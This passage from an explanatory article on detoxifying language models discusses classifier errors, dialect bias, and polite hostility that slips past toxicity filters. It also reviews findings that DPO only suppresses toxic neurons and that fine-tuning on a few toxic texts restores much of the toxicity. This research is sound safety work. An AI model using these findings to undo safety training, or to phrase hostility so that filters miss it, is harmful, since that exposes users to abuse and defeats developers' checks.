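A classifier can also make a detoxified model look worse than it is. Suppose training cuts the number of toxic texts from 100 to 10 and the classifier's error rates stay the same. If it now flags 8 toxic texts and 22 harmless ones, false alarms make up 73% of its flags, up from 20% before training.

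Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Many of these false alarms mentioned minority groups. For the model with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Pushing the score lower still could mainly teach the model to avoid the word.

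Perspective's errors can also create differences between dialects that human raters don't find. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the unfiltered model's toxicity probability, measured with Perspective, was 72% after African American English and 59% after white-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and with 100 samples per dialect the raters could have missed a small difference. Still, the 13-point gap in Perspective's results is weak evidence that the model treats the two dialects differently.

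The best evidence that detoxification works despite the shared classifier comes from the human ratings of SGEAT. Across the 19 models that Wang and colleagues compared, average human ratings and average Perspective scores correlated at 0.97, so people ranked the models much as Perspective did.

A high correlation between people's ratings and Perspective's scores doesn't mean that they agree on how much toxicity there is. If people always found half as much as Perspective, the correlation would still be 1. In the self-debiasing test by Schick and colleagues, crowd workers found only about 60% as much. Averaging over 300 prompts per model also cancels out many errors on individual texts.

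SGEAT's raters were also unlikely to find toxicity that Perspective had missed, because for each prompt they saw only the continuation with the highest Perspective score. To look for missed toxicity, a developer has to have people rate low-scoring texts too. If 2% of those texts are toxic, rating 300 will turn up about six.

An easier check is to use different classifiers for training and grading. Welbl and colleagues filtered the baseline model's output with a BERT classifier they had trained on public comments, then graded the result with Perspective. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 44% to 5%, so the improvement can't come only from the quirks of a single classifier. The two classifiers may still make some of the same errors.

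### Polite but hateful text

Toxicity detection probably misses some hostility that contains no rude words. Word lists can't catch it, as Wang and colleagues illustrate with the sentence "poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses". A classifier may catch some, but it has learned from comments in which hostility and swearing often appear together.

Training can push a model toward more polite hostility. If the loss penalizes "idiot" and "moron" but the classifier doesn't flag "a burden on decent people", some of the probability that the insults lose can go to that phrase. Measured toxicity then falls even though the message is the same. Similarly, in the rewritten corpus, a claim about Jews lost its slur but kept the conspiracy theory.

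No study described here measures how often detoxification has this effect, but the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much filters might miss. One guardrail, MD-Judge, flagged 2,948 (1.1%) of 257,210 sentences that had passed all four filters, placing them in a category that covers toxicity and the portrayal of social groups. Far fewer may be hateful, since the annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged.

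The guardrails and people also disagreed about what to remove. One sentence that passed every filter accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but an annotator worried that removing it would mean losing a political point of view. The developer has to decide which opinions the model may express before a better classifier can settle such cases.

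Welbl and colleagues recommend dividing toxicity into types and testing each separately. A developer could report separate results for profanity, threats and implicit hate speech, and have members of the targeted groups rate the implicit hate speech. The separate results would show whether a lower overall score comes mainly from less swearing.

A model that writes politely about a group may still be prejudiced against it. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues on models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. The models wrote positively about African Americans when a prompt named their race, but made negative judgments when only the dialect suggested it. Toxicity prompts in standard English would not reveal this prejudice.

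### Does DPO remove the ability or route around it?

A model that produces little toxic text may still be able to write it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for that ability inside GPT-2 Medium before and after training with DPO, the loss that compares acceptable and toxic texts. The training pairs were mostly self-generated. GPT-2 continued Wikipedia sentences normally to produce the acceptable texts, and PPLM steered it to produce the toxic ones.

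Each layer of the model contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron has a trigger vector k and an output vector v. If x is the model's internal state at that point, the neurons together add

Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) · vᵢ

to it, where f is close to zero for negative inputs. Some of the output vectors make insults more likely. Suppose k · x is 2 for such a neuron, and its output raises the logit of "idiot" by 1 for each unit of activation. The logit then rises by about 2. If training changes earlier layers so that k · x becomes −3, the neuron adds almost nothing, although its own weights are the same as before.

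Lee and colleagues found that DPO worked much like this. The average toxicity score on the "challenging" prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet the weights had barely changed, and the vectors that promote insults remained. Small changes across many layers had moved the model's internal state away from the region that triggers them. When the researchers made a few of these vectors easier to trigger, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

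In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) agree that DPO hardly changes the weights but dispute the importance of the toxic neurons. They took four models before DPO, set only the most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations, and measured how much toxicity fell. In GPT-2 Medium, the toxicity score fell from 0.545 to 0.465, while full DPO training lowered it to 0.210, so these neurons account for 24% of the effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, they account for only 3%.

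The rest of the effect comes from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. After DPO, a little over half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, with a net reduction. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also describes toxicity as distributed across layers, and reports poor results from a technique like those used to remove dangerous knowledge. So a developer can't expect to remove toxicity by deleting a few neurons. The newer results still support the view that DPO suppresses the model's ability to produce toxic text instead of erasing it.

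### Does toxicity come back after more training?

If a detoxified model still has the ability to write toxic text, further training could bring the toxicity back. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tested this by fine-tuning detoxified models again, either on 1,000 harmless texts or on a handful of toxic ones. The table gives average toxicity scores on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. NPO is related to DPO but only makes the unwanted text less likely, and REPO is the paper's own method.

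| Model and method | Untouched | Detoxified | Then trained on harmless text | Then trained on a few toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.237 | 0.357 |
| GPT-2 Medium, NPO | 0.513 | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.377 |
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.207 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Gemma 2B, NPO | 0.486 | 0.439 | 0.453 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.216 | 0.257 |

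Fine-tuning on harmless text brought back little toxicity in most cases, but it undid a quarter of DPO's improvement on Gemma. Fine-tuning on a few toxic texts undid nearly half of DPO's improvement on GPT-2. The harmless texts came from the acceptable half of the detoxification data, so they were more likely to preserve the detoxification than the text a customer might use. The researchers didn't run this test on SGEAT or the unlikelihood loss. Of the methods they did test, NPO is the most similar to the unlikelihood loss, but it had barely detoxified Gemma before the fine-tuning.

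REPO is designed to remove the difference between toxic and acceptable text from the model's internal vectors. A small classifier predicts from each token's vector whether it comes from a toxic or an acceptable continuation. The language model is trained to make the classifier fail, while a second loss keeps its predictions on acceptable text close to the original model's. Toxicity still rose after later training on toxic examples, but it stayed lower than with DPO. Circuit Breakers also works on internal vectors, but it left GPT-2 with a toxicity score of 0.678 after training on toxic examples, higher than before any detoxification.

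REPO could weaken the model's ability to recognize toxicity, which SLUNG was designed to preserve. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on MMLU, but that benchmark doesn't test whether a model can tell abuse from ordinary text. A developer who also wants to use the model for moderation should measure recognition separately.

A developer who fine-tunes a detoxified model should repeat the toxicity test each time, even if the new data are harmless. Before releasing the weights, the developer can fine-tune copies on harmless and toxic text to see how easily the improvement disappears. Filtering toxic documents out of the original training data would keep the model from learning as much toxic language. But the strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried lowered accuracy on LAMBADA from 50.1% to 34.9%, and the model still produced toxic text for 41% of toxic prompts.
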